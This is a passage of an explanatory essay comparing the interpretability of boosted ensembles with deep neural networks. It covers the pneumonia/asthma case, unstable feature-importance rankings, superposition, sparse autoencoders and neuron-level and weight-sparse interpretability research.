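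Shree Charran R (2023) reports in *Cross Feature Selection to Eliminate Spurious Interactions and Single Feature Dominance* that explainable boosting machines can include false pair effects involving redundant features, and that one feature can dominate all the pairs. A reader then has to combine that feature's own curve with several pair maps to see how the model uses it. In the paper's tests on three standard data sets, other ways of choosing features gave more stable choices and better predictions. The list of contributions can therefore describe the model exactly even when the choice of items on it depends partly on chance during training.

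Seet and colleagues also describe neural additive models, which replace each curve with a small neural network. Each network receives only one feature, so one can still plot its output as a curve and read off that feature's contribution. This suggests that explainable boosting machines are readable because they keep the features separate, and that boosting is just one way to fit the curves.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

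The best-known example of what people can learn by reading such a model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. The researchers also tried a program that learned explicit rules, one of which was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

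The rule described a real pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent patients with asthma home without the care they needed.

Nobody had seen the asthma pattern in the neural networks, but the researchers assumed the networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to correct it, but were more worried about similar patterns they did not know about. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers decided that the networks were too risky for real patients and instead used logistic regression, a simpler model with one weight per feature. The logistic regression model had also learned that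 asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model of the same kind as an explainable boosting machine on data from that project. The data set covered 14,199 patients, about 11 percent of whom had died. The model used 46 features and 10 pairs of features, so 56 graphs show all of it. The age graph rises from about −0.25 for patients under 50 to about 0.35 for those 85 and over. If these scores are log-odds, as is usual in such models, and the patient is otherwise average, the risk of death rises from roughly 9 percent to roughly 15 percent.

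The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients who had asthma. Caruana and colleagues write that an expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Because the model only adds up its terms, neither change alters the other 55 graphs.

In the other graphs, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, and would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed it. The heart-rate graph showed no patients between 40 and 120 beats per minute, because the data used 0 for a normal or unmeasured heart rate, which applied to 91 percent of patients. Someone who saw only the predictions would probably have missed this use of 0.

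Still, a graph doesn't show whether the pattern in it is a mistake. The asthma graph looked wrong because doctors know that asthma is dangerous for people with pneumonia, and explaining the graph took knowledge of hospital practice. A plausible but false pattern could easily have passed the same inspection. The model was also right about the patients in the data, so testing its accuracy on similar patients would not have exposed the problem.

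The timing of the repair also matters. In a report in Communications of the ACM, Caruana advised leaving as many variables as possible in a model during training and removing them only afterwards. If an expert removes asthma before training, the model can learn the same pattern from variables correlated with asthma, where it is harder to find. Because of such correlations, the terms for lung disease and chest pain might carry some of the effect of asthma even after an expert has deleted the asthma term.

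The case is good evidence that readable models can reveal dangerous patterns, but it is weaker evidence about boosting. A rule learner exposed the asthma pattern first, and logistic regression showed it too. Neither method used boosting. Boosting made it possible to fit flexible curves, and Caruana and colleagues report that the resulting model was slightly more accurate than logistic regression. The comparison with neural networks is also less direct than it looks, because the researchers rejected the networks without knowing what those networks had learned.

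### Rudin's argument and ordinary boosted trees

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should use interpretable models for decisions in areas such as medicine and criminal justice, instead of building a second model to explain one that nobody understands. A separate explanation cannot be completely faithful, because if it matched the original model everywhere, it could replace the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is wrong about the other 10 percent, and the person affected can't tell which group they are in.

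Additive models of boosted stumps avoid this problem because their curves are the model. They also fit Rudin's idea of an interpretable model, which includes models whose form is limited in some useful way, and Rudin lists additivity as one such limit. Rudin denied that interpretable models must be less accurate, at least where the data consist of meaningful features. If that is right, there is little reason to risk using a model that nobody can understand.

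However, Rudin's argument does not extend to boosted ensembles in general. Rudin grouped boosted decision trees with deep neural networks and random forests (large collections of trees that vote) as complex models, and contrasted them with simple models such as logistic regression and short lists of rules. Caruana and colleagues likewise say that boosted trees, random forests and neural networks usually are not intelligible.

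Seet and colleagues put boosted trees somewhere in between. They write that boosting makes trees harder to interpret, but that each branching point still compares one feature with one threshold. A program can therefore efficiently compute exact values for a standard measure of each feature's contribution to a prediction, whereas it has to approximate them for deep networks. This is an advantage over networks, but the values come from a separate calculation, and a person could not get them by reading the trees with the largest weights.

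## The case that the top classifiers explain little

The popular claim is that the few classifiers with the largest voting weights are enough to explain an ensemble. Critics can first ask how much of the vote those classifiers hold.

### Shares of the vote

If a few classifiers hold more than half of the total voting weight and all vote the same way, the others cannot change the decision. Whether a few classifiers hold that much depends on how quickly the errors rise during training. In a 2015 blog post, Jeremy Kun boosted 20 decision stumps on data from the 1994 US census to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The post lists each round's error, and the AdaBoost formula converts those errors into the voting weights below.

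| Round | Error | Voting weight | Share of the vote (percent) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.70 | 21.2 |
| 2 | 0.231 | 0.60 | 18.3 |
| 3 | 0.308 | 0.40 | 12.3 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.380 and 0.392 | 0.24 and 0.22 | 14.2 together |
| 6 to 14 | 0.432 to 0.459 | 0.08 to 0.14 | 29.1 together |
| 15 to 20 | 0.473 to 0.505 | −0.01 to 0.05 | 4.8 together |

The top three stumps hold about 52 percent of the vote, so when they agree, the other 17 can't outvote them. For this ensemble, the popular advice therefore works on every input where the top three agree.

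The top three stumps can't always agree, however. In the second round, the people the first stump got wrong carry half of the total example weight. The second stump's errors carry only 23.1 percent of the total, so it must be right about at least 54 percent of the people the first stump got wrong. Since the first stump was wrong about 19.9 percent of the people in the training set, these two stumps, the heaviest in the ensemble, disagree about at least 10.7 percent of them. For those people, the top three stumps' votes give one side a lead of at most 0.50, while the other 17 stumps have a combined voting weight of 1.58.

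In a larger ensemble, the top classifiers may hold a much smaller share of the vote. Viola and Jones do not publish the voting weights of their 200-feature face classifier, only rough error ranges for the features selected early and late. Suppose, within those ranges, that ten features have an error of 0.2 and the other 190 an error of 0.45. The voting weights would then be 0.69 and 0.10, and the top ten features would hold about 27 percent of the vote. The two famous features would hold about 5 percent. Even if the top ten all voted "face", 130 of the other 190 could outvote them.

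This illustration depends heavily on the error rates assumed for the later rounds. If they were all 0.40, the top ten features would hold 15 percent of the vote, but if they were all 0.49, the top ten would hold 65 percent. Without the classifier's actual weights, nobody can say whether a few features could ever settle one of its decisions.

The best reply is that the light classifiers' votes partly cancel out, so the heavy classifiers' share of the vote understates their influence. Suppose the 190 light classifiers voted independently and at random, with even odds. Their sum would typically be within about 1.4 of zero, while ten heavy classifiers that agreed would contribute 6.9 and practically always win. If the heavy classifiers split six to four, their lead would be only 1.4, and the light classifiers would overturn it about one time in six.

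Boosting selects each low-weight feature to do well on the windows that earlier features got wrong, so its votes are not random. On those windows, the low-weight features should tend to vote against the high-weight ones. The top classifiers are therefore a fair guide to easy inputs but a worse guide to difficult ones, which are often the ones people want explained.

### What a voting weight measures

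A large voting weight also doesn't show that a classifier mattered to a particular decision. The weight reflects accuracy only on the reweighted examples of one round, as in the invented face example. Kun asks why one wouldn't stop and use a weak classifier that had zero error in some round. Such a classifier may be perfect only under that round's example weights and make many mistakes on the original data.

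The fifteenth stump in the census run has an error of 0.505, slightly worse than guessing, so its voting weight is negative and the ensemble adds the opposite of its vote. This can happen because Kun's program chooses each stump using 500 randomly drawn examples but measures its error on the whole training set. The effect here is tiny, but anyone who read the stump's rule without the sign of its weight would get the direction of its effect on the prediction wrong.

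A stump with a small weight can decide the outcome. Suppose a spam filter has three stumps with errors of 0.12, 0.14 and 0.40, and therefore voting weights of 1.00, 0.91 and 0.20. The filter labels a message "spam" if the sum of the weighted votes is positive.

| Unknown sender (1.00) | Contains "prize" (0.91) | Sent at night (0.20) | Sum | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| spam | spam | not spam | +1.71 | spam |
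| spam | not spam | spam | +0.29 | spam |
| spam | not spam | not spam | −0.11 | not spam |
| not spam | spam | spam | +0.11 | spam |
| not spam | spam | not spam | −0.29 | not spam |

The "sent at night" stump holds less than 10 percent of the vote, but it decides the result whenever the other two disagree. Any two of the stumps can outvote the third, so the filter is a simple majority vote and would make the same decisions if all three weights were equal. The same is true of the invented three-stump face classifier, and would be true of Kun's top three stumps if they were the whole ensemble.

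Defenders can reply that one should read the list of votes for each input. For the message in the third row, the list shows that either of the two "not spam" stumps could have reversed the decision. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it give up the popular claim, because the list has to include the votes with low weights.

### Importance scores that disagree

Software for boosted trees usually offers another kind of summary, an importance score for each feature. There are several such scores, and they can rank the same features differently. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compare these four:

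- Gain is the total reduction in training error from all the branching points that use the feature.
- Split count is the number of branching points that use it.
- Permutation importance is the increase in the model's error when someone shuffles the feature's values among the examples.
- The mean SHAP value is based on single predictions. One reveals the features to the model one at a time, notes how much each changes the expected prediction, and averages the changes over all possible orders. The importance score is the average size of these values, ignoring their signs.

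Their example is a tree that predicts a patient's risk from fever and cough. A quarter of the patients have both symptoms, a quarter have only a fever, a quarter have only a cough, and a quarter have neither. The original model gives a score of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, so the two symptoms matter equally. A changed model adds 10 points for a cough, so patients with both symptoms score 90, those with only a cough score 10, and the rest score 0. Cough now matters more than fever, and the changed tree branches on cough first and fever second.

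The average score in the changed model is 25, and the average squared distance from it is 1,425. Branching on cough separates patients with an average of 50 from patients with an average of 0, which reduces the average squared distance to 800, a gain of 625. Branching on fever then removes the remaining 800. Fever gets the larger gain because the tree uses it last, and the effect of combining the two symptoms is counted toward the last branch.

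SHAP values avoid this by averaging each symptom's contribution over both orders. For a patient with a cough and a fever, revealing the cough first raises the expected score from 25 to 50, and revealing the fever then raises it to 90. Revealing the fever first raises the expected score from 25 to 45, and revealing the cough then raises it to 90. Cough therefore gets the average of 25 and 45, or 35, and fever gets the average of 40 and 20, or 30.

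Working out all four scores for the changed model gives:

| Score | Fever | Cough | Ranked first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain | 800 | 625 | fever |
| Split count | 2 | 1 | fever |
| Permutation importance | 1,600 | 2,050 | cough |
| Mean SHAP value | 20 | 25 | cough |

In the original model, which branches on fever first, cough had a gain of 800. Making the model rely more on cough lowered that gain to 625. Lundberg and colleagues call a score with this fault inconsistent and show that SHAP values do not have it.

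The disagreement is a smaller problem for boosted stumps than for boosted trees. A stump splits only once, so no feature can get credit for being second within it. Gain still depends on the order of the rounds, because each round can reduce only the error left by earlier ones. Even a score that describes one trained model well may change after retraining.

### Many equally good models

In *Statistical Modeling*, the statistician Leo Breiman (2001) argued that a data set usually allows many models that are about equally accurate but describe the data differently. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. With 30 variables, for example, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Breiman gives three possible equations with errors within 1 percent of each other. Together they use 14 variables, and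 only one variable appears in more than one equation, with a weight of −0.6 in one and −13.2 in the other.

Decision trees have the same problem. Breiman found that removing a random 2 or 3 percent of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same error on new cases.

AdaBoost selects a feature in each round. If two of the face detector's near-duplicate features have nearly equal errors, a few different training faces could change which one it selects. It then reweights the examples, which brings the other feature's error close to one half, so AdaBoost probably won't select that feature in the next round. A reader of the finished ensemble would see one feature with a large voting weight and no sign of the other.

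In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied this effect in gradient boosting, a variant that fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones. When several features carry similar information, a tiny difference decides which one the first tree uses. That tree accounts for part of the error that any of them could have explained, and the feature it used keeps a small advantage in later rounds.

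Adding more trees made the importance rankings less repeatable. In simulated data with groups of closely related features, a single model of about 15,000 trees gave the least repeatable rankings of nine methods. Its rankings from different runs had an average correlation of 0.938, compared with 0.977 for rankings averaged over independently trained models. The gap was much larger on real breast tumour measurements, where averaging raised the correlation from 0.376 to 0.925.

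The effect also occurs with stumps. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, trained ensembles of 100 boosting rounds on groups of equally useful features. When the features in a group had a correlation of 0.9, ensembles of stumps used the leading feature about twice as often as the others. This ratio is roughly 1/(1 − αr²), where r is the correlation and α is the share of a feature's information that one threshold captures. They found that α was about 0.6 for stumps, which gives a ratio of 1.95.

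In the breast-tumour data, the perimeter and the area of the largest cell nuclei are two features with a correlation of 0.98. Retraining the model reversed their order of importance 48 percent of the time. In another test, Caraker and colleagues changed only the training sample, using a different random 80 percent of the data each time, and 45 pairs of features still swapped order of importance more than a tenth of the time. Of 77 public data sets, 68 percent had at least one such pair.

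They also proved that no method of ranking features can avoid the problem completely. If either of two features can be the more important one in equally good models, a ranking that always puts the first above the second will be wrong about some of those models. The ranking must therefore change from model to model, misdescribe some models or rank the two features equally.

How much this matters depends on what the features mean. If one face detector compares the eyes with the cheeks and another makes the same comparison a pixel lower, the same explanation in words fits both. Perimeter and area both show that the nuclei are large. But in a simulation with 10,000 loan applications, the main reason for rejection varied across 25 models for 43 percent of rejected applicants. The most common change was between salary and bonus, and an applicant might respond differently to those two reasons.

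Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also about equally useful. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs in a set of 32,581 real loans, because one feature in each correlated pair was clearly more important than the other. More data probably also makes rankings more stable. *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (2026) reports on random forests, which also combine many trees but without boosting. Over 100 random splits of the data, the top feature's importance typically varied by about 1 percent of its average on one set of student records, but by 21 percent on a smaller set.

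The strongest reply, when comparing the two kinds of model, is that neural networks do worse on this test. On the breast-tumour data, 87 percent of feature pairs were unstable in neural networks, compared with 37 percent in boosted trees. Some of the networks' instability could come from noise, because their importance values were estimates. But when Caraker and colleagues recomputed the values for a single fixed network, estimation noise alone made only 11 percent of pairs unstable.

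*A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) compares the five most important features across 20 retrainings of each model. On a scale from 0 (no features in common) to 1 (identical sets), the average overlap was 0.80 for boosted trees and 0.38 for a neural network. So the top features of a boosted ensemble can be partly arbitrary and still be more repeatable than a network's.

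Breiman suggested combining many competing models, which can make the result both more accurate and more stable. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that ensembles may have the same problem, because many different ones may also fit the data equally well. Averaging importance scores over independently trained ensembles, as Caraker and colleagues do, makes the scores largely repeatable. But the average describes what such ensembles tend to rely on, and the one that made a given decision may have relied on something else.

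### Readable parts and unreadable wholes

Even a perfectly stable ensemble can be too large to understand. Breiman graded single decision trees A+ for interpretability. He had once shown a group of Colorado judges a large tree about delays in criminal trials, and afterward he heard one of them say that the longer delays it showed in a particular district were no surprise. But Breiman gave an F to a vote of 100 trees, even though anyone could put each tree on a screen in the same way. He still recommended such votes because they were much more accurate. On a data set of letters of the alphabet, a single tree had an error rate of 12.4 percent, compared with 3.4 percent for a forest.

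Lipton extends the argument about size to neural networks, saying that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy list of rules or a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a fairly compact network. A network with ten inputs and one layer of five units, for example, has only 55 connection strengths, though it could not detect faces. The 200-feature face classifier has 200 thresholds and 200 voting weights, as well as the positions of all the rectangles.

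If a person checking the face detector by hand needed ten seconds per stump, the 200-feature classifier would take 33 minutes and the full cascade of 6,060 features nearly 17 hours. A rejection by the first stage would take 20 seconds. Few people would call 17 hours reasonable. Lipton accepts that people may disagree about what counts as a reasonable time, but argues that human limits leave room for only so much disagreement.

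Someone who has read all the rules may also not know what they do together. Twenty stumps can vote in 1,048,576 different ways. A person could memorise every rule and weight in Kun's ensemble and still need a computer to work out which combinations of votes lead to "more than $50,000". Some questions of this kind are provably hard for computers too.

Lipton also notes that deep networks usually work on raw or lightly processed data, so at least their inputs have a clear meaning. To match a network's accuracy, a linear model often needs heavily engineered features, which make its weights harder to interpret. Boosted stumps also need features with clear meanings to be interpretable.

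The main reply is that if the stumps reduce to a few curves, people can read the curves instead. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* treats additive models as decomposable even when they are computationally complex, because people can look at each curve separately. Good software also helps. In the 2013 post for MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Muehlhauser asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the interface people use to inspect it. A program that merges stumps and sorts their contributions makes an ensemble easier to read without changing its decisions, though it would do little for the face detector.

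Another reply is that a large ensemble may be unnecessary. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, uses Breiman's observation about equally good models to argue against his view that accurate models must be complicated. When outcomes are partly random, many different models predict about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models, the more likely it is to include a simple one. In Rudin's example, a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, boosting did no better than logistic regression, and the simpler model let engineers spot problems in the data.

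If Rudin is right, the Rashomon effect weakens the case for treating the top features of one ensemble as the true explanation, but it improves the chance of finding a readable model. Rudin limits the argument to problems with random outcomes, such as predicting crime or illness. Recognising objects in images is different because whether a picture contains a chair is not random, and Rudin accepts that very complex neural networks dominate such tasks. Face detection is one of these tasks, so the argument gives little reason to expect that a short, readable face detector could match the complex ones.

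## The case that deep networks can be read too

If nobody can build a short face detector that works well, the practical choice is between a large ensemble and a large network. Some researchers think people can read both, and that they differ only in how much work that takes. One argument for this view is that a stage of the Viola-Jones detector is a small neural network.

### A detector stage as a two-layer network

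Viola and Jones point out that adding up the pixels in a rectangle is the same as multiplying every pixel in the window by 1 inside the rectangle and by 0 outside it, then adding up the products. A rectangle feature uses 1 for the pixels it adds, −1 for the pixels it subtracts and 0 for the rest. A unit in a network's first layer also multiplies each pixel by a number, its connection strength, and adds up the products. In the invented patch of 16 pixels, the strengths are 1 for the two cheek pixels, −1 for the two eye pixels and 0 for the other 12, which gives 8 + 9 − 2 − 1 = 14. Dividing by the patch's standard deviation of about 1.98 gives 7.1, so a stump with a threshold of 5 would vote "face".

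A plain unit can't do that division, because the standard deviation changes from window to window. The match is therefore exact only if a program normalises the window first, which is also common with neural networks.

As in Freund and Schapire's proof, the weighted vote is the second layer. Viola and Jones write that the finished classifier "takes the form of a perceptron", an old name for a single unit that adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with a threshold. In a note about boosting small networks, they add that boosted perceptrons form a two-layer perceptron, which is in principle much more powerful than one layer. A stump on a normalised window is a perceptron whose inputs are pixels, so the note also applies to their own detector. The cascade adds a third layer with one unit, which outputs "face" only if all 38 stages do, so stopping at the first rejection saves time without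 changing the decision.

Viewed as a network, the 200-feature classifier has 200 × 576 = 115,200 connection strengths in its first layer. Ordinary training would set each one separately, but AdaBoost chooses each unit's 576 strengths together, as one of 160,000 predefined patterns. Identifying one of these patterns takes 18 bits, whereas specifying 576 free strengths takes 4,608 bits, even at only eight bits each. This is why a phrase like "eyes against cheeks" can describe a whole unit.

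AdaBoost also leaves each stump unchanged once it is added, and no stump uses another's output. In a deep network, later units combine the outputs of earlier ones, so understanding one unit may require understanding many others first. But depth can also help the reader, because a unit several layers up may respond to wheels or dogs' heads, which people have words for, while a difference between two rectangles often has no name.

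These differences all come from limits that designers put on the model, and designers can limit networks too. Networks can also be arranged in a cascade. Viola and Jones describe an earlier face detector, by Rowley and others, in which a fast neural network picked out candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one.

### Curves and cars in an image network

Much of the early work on reading deep networks used InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Around 2020, Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others studied a family of its units that each respond to curves facing a particular way. They looked at the photographs that activated each unit most, tested the units on artificial curves, and traced the connection strengths back through the earlier layers. They found that a curve unit adds up the outputs of units that detect short lines, whose angles change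 gradually along the curve.

The researchers then used this account to set the connection strengths of a small network by hand, and its units also detected curves. This is good evidence for the account, because the handmade network would probably have failed if the account had left out something essential.

The car detector is in a later layer. *Zoom In*, a 2020 article by the same group, explains how it works by examining its connections to units that detect windows and wheels. The connection strengths from the window unit are positive in the upper part of the car unit's area and negative in the lower part, and those from the wheel unit are the reverse. The car unit therefore responds to windows above wheels. This is the same kind of rule as "a dark band above a bright band", except that somebody first has to work out what the window and wheel units do.

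In the next layer, the car unit had strong connections to several units that mainly responded to dogs. Olah and colleagues concluded that the network was storing "car" in a mixture of unrelated units and called this superposition.

### Superposition

Anthropic (2023) argued that we usually can't read a network by finding out what each unit, or neuron, responds to, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

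Superposition would explain such neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons but needs to store three concepts. It can give each concept its own combination of activations:

| Concept | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Letter | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the numbers in that concept's row, adds the products and replaces a negative total with zero. If the image shows only a wheel, the activations are 1 and 0. The check for "wheel" gives 1 and the other two give −0.5, which becomes zero, so all three results are correct. If the image shows a wheel and a dog, the rows for those two concepts add up to activations of 0.5 and 0.87. The checks for "wheel" and "dog" then each give 0.5 and the check for "letter" gives zero, so the right concepts are detected, but at half strength.

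The arrangement works well as long as concepts rarely occur together, and a layer with thousands of neurons can hold far more combinations with little overlap. But neither neuron means anything by itself. Neuron 1's activation falls for both dogs and letters, and neuron 2 doesn't respond to wheels.

Seet and colleagues expect superposition in any highly connected network that has more things to represent than parameters. They argue that attempts to assign a concept to one part of such a network will typically fail. If they are right, boosted stumps have an advantage that would remain even with better tools for inspecting neurons.

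### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the superposition in the first. It takes the activations of one layer as input and has many more units than that layer, sometimes millions. Training pushes it to reproduce those activations from its own units while keeping nearly all of those units at zero for any one input. In the example above, an autoencoder with three units could end up with one each for wheels, dogs and letters. Researchers then name each unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most.

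An autoencoder's copy of a network's activations is imperfect. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) considers a language model whose later layers receive the copy from one of the best autoencoders of the time instead of the original activations. It estimates that the model usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate is for an autoencoder at a single layer, and tracing a whole computation takes autoencoders at several layers. The estimate is also an extrapolation, and newer autoencoders may do better.

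Explanations made from autoencoder units can also be very large. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) note that one earlier method needed thousands of units and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a model's behaviour. Another method worked on commercial models, but it did not fully explain what determines which earlier words the models use, and it gave clean results only with a separate analysis for each prompt.

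Anthropic described two more practical problems in 2026. The first, reported in May, is that autoencoder-like tools often produce groups of units that look nearly identical but affect the model differently. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two units were active on the word "green". Both had similar top examples and made green-related words more likely, yet they had different effects on the answer. A reader could plausibly name both units "green" without knowing what either does. The second problem, reported in June, is that activations accumulate quickly over a long text. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If 50 autoencoder units are active on each token, a reader has 50,000 activations to interpret in a 1,000-token answer. Averaging over the whole answer first reduces this to 50, but the reader can no longer see which words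 the units responded to.

An autoencoder is also a second model built to explain a first, which Rudin advised against. Reading its units helps a person understand the network only to the extent that the autoencoder accurately reproduces the network's activations.

### Back to single neurons

Several recent studies skip the autoencoder and return to the network's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that explanations made from neurons can be as compact as those made from autoencoder units. On one grammar task, about 100 neurons were enough to control what the model did.

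*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) presents the boldest version of this view. In it, Cammarata, who helped find the car circuit, argues that the group misread it. If the network had stored "car" among the dog units, some later unit should recover "car" from their combination, and none does. Cammarata now thinks the connections are an ordinary case of units sharing useful parts, and knows of no other published circuit with the pattern that superposition predicts.

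Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that engineers had later introduced to help deep layers learn. In the retrained version, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. The small ones used broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things in one neuron. This suggests that deep networks were hard to read at least partly because of fixable faults in their design.

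Cammarata gives figures for Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate "pole". Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, although it used a different model and tools.

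The estimate depends heavily on what counts as one job. In one of Cammarata's examples, a neuron first detected the letters "iy", then grew during training to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata treats this as one job with an offshoot, but a stricter reader might count the spelling and the phrase as two. The estimate also depends on how many of a neuron's weak activations one includes. Cammarata knows these networks well, but calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis, so the number is a rough estimate rather than a measurement.

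In the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied another Qwen model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations they examined, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent, so its predictions depend mostly on strong activations. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they tested, and a second model used the descriptions to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, with 95 percent accuracy.

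That test is easier than it sounds, because the comparison passages were random text, and a vague description can be enough to tell a passage about Colorado from a random one. A harder test switched a neuron off and replaced its activations with values guessed from the description. The guessed values undid 73 percent of the maximum damage this method could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

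inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a small share of a huge number can still be a large number. The post reports tests on 23 open models of how many neurons each must keep per token for its error to rise by no more than the same 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number of neurons rises about twentyfold. The other families in the table also need more neurons as they grow:

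| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

This matters more to a reader than the share does, for the reason Lipton gave about large rule lists. To predict one token, the largest Gemma 3 model needs about 47 times as many neurons as the whole face detector has features. The face detector answers only one yes-or-no question, while the language model can write about almost anything. But even if each of those 286,000 neurons had a clear name, nobody could read through the list.

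### What a neuron adds

Researchers usually describe a neuron by the inputs that activate it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, looked instead at what each neuron contributes to the output. In the language models they studied, a neuron responds to something in the text and then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the strength of its response, to a running total that later layers use. A BoosTexter rule works similarly, checking for a term and then adding a fixed vote for or against every category.

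In one example, a neuron in a Llama model fires on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the Gospel of John. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers, so a reader does not have to interpret it anew for each layer. They usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact. Knowledge in these models therefore seems to be spread across many neurons but still readable, much as a boosted ensemble spreads a decision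 over many stumps.

The comparison with BoosTexter fails at the next step. BoosTexter's rules all check the document itself, and their votes go straight into the final score. A neuron in a late layer responds to the running total, which includes the contributions of thousands of earlier neurons. A reader who knows that a neuron adds "John" still doesn't know what made it fire, and later layers may use or cancel the addition.

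The neurons are still useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to change a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need extra training, and to help an auditor find hidden behaviours. The neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Networks trained with few connections

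Stumps are readable because of the limits on them, and designers can limit a neural network in a similar way. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, did this with small language models trained on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest connection strengths in each part of the network and set the rest to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one strength in 1,000 was not zero.

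They then gave the models 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than the circuits in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while keeping the rest of the network made the network much worse at the corresponding task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

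The simplest circuit closes a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. It works in two steps:

1. In the first layer, one neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head (a part that copies information from earlier in the text) uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the current position. The sign of that value determines which mark the model predicts.

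The full diagram has 12 nodes and 9 connections. Few boosted ensembles have an explanation this short. However, the main components have 41 connections to the network in total, so the nine in the diagram describe only what those components do in this task. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes on ordinary code and found that only some kept exactly the same meaning.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one or two square brackets. It measures how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model did make this error, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. Gao and colleagues would have been unlikely to find the error so directly if their reading of the circuit had been plausible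 but wrong.

Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, removing more connections makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A larger network with the same number of nonzero strengths improves both, but Gao and colleagues had not kept networks readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero strengths. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ordinary ones. Restricting boosting to stumps involves a milder version of the same trade-off.

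Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse network to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two together, with simple translators between their layers, and changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark. Translating that change into the ordinary network made it much more likely to predict the other mark. A test on a second task had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

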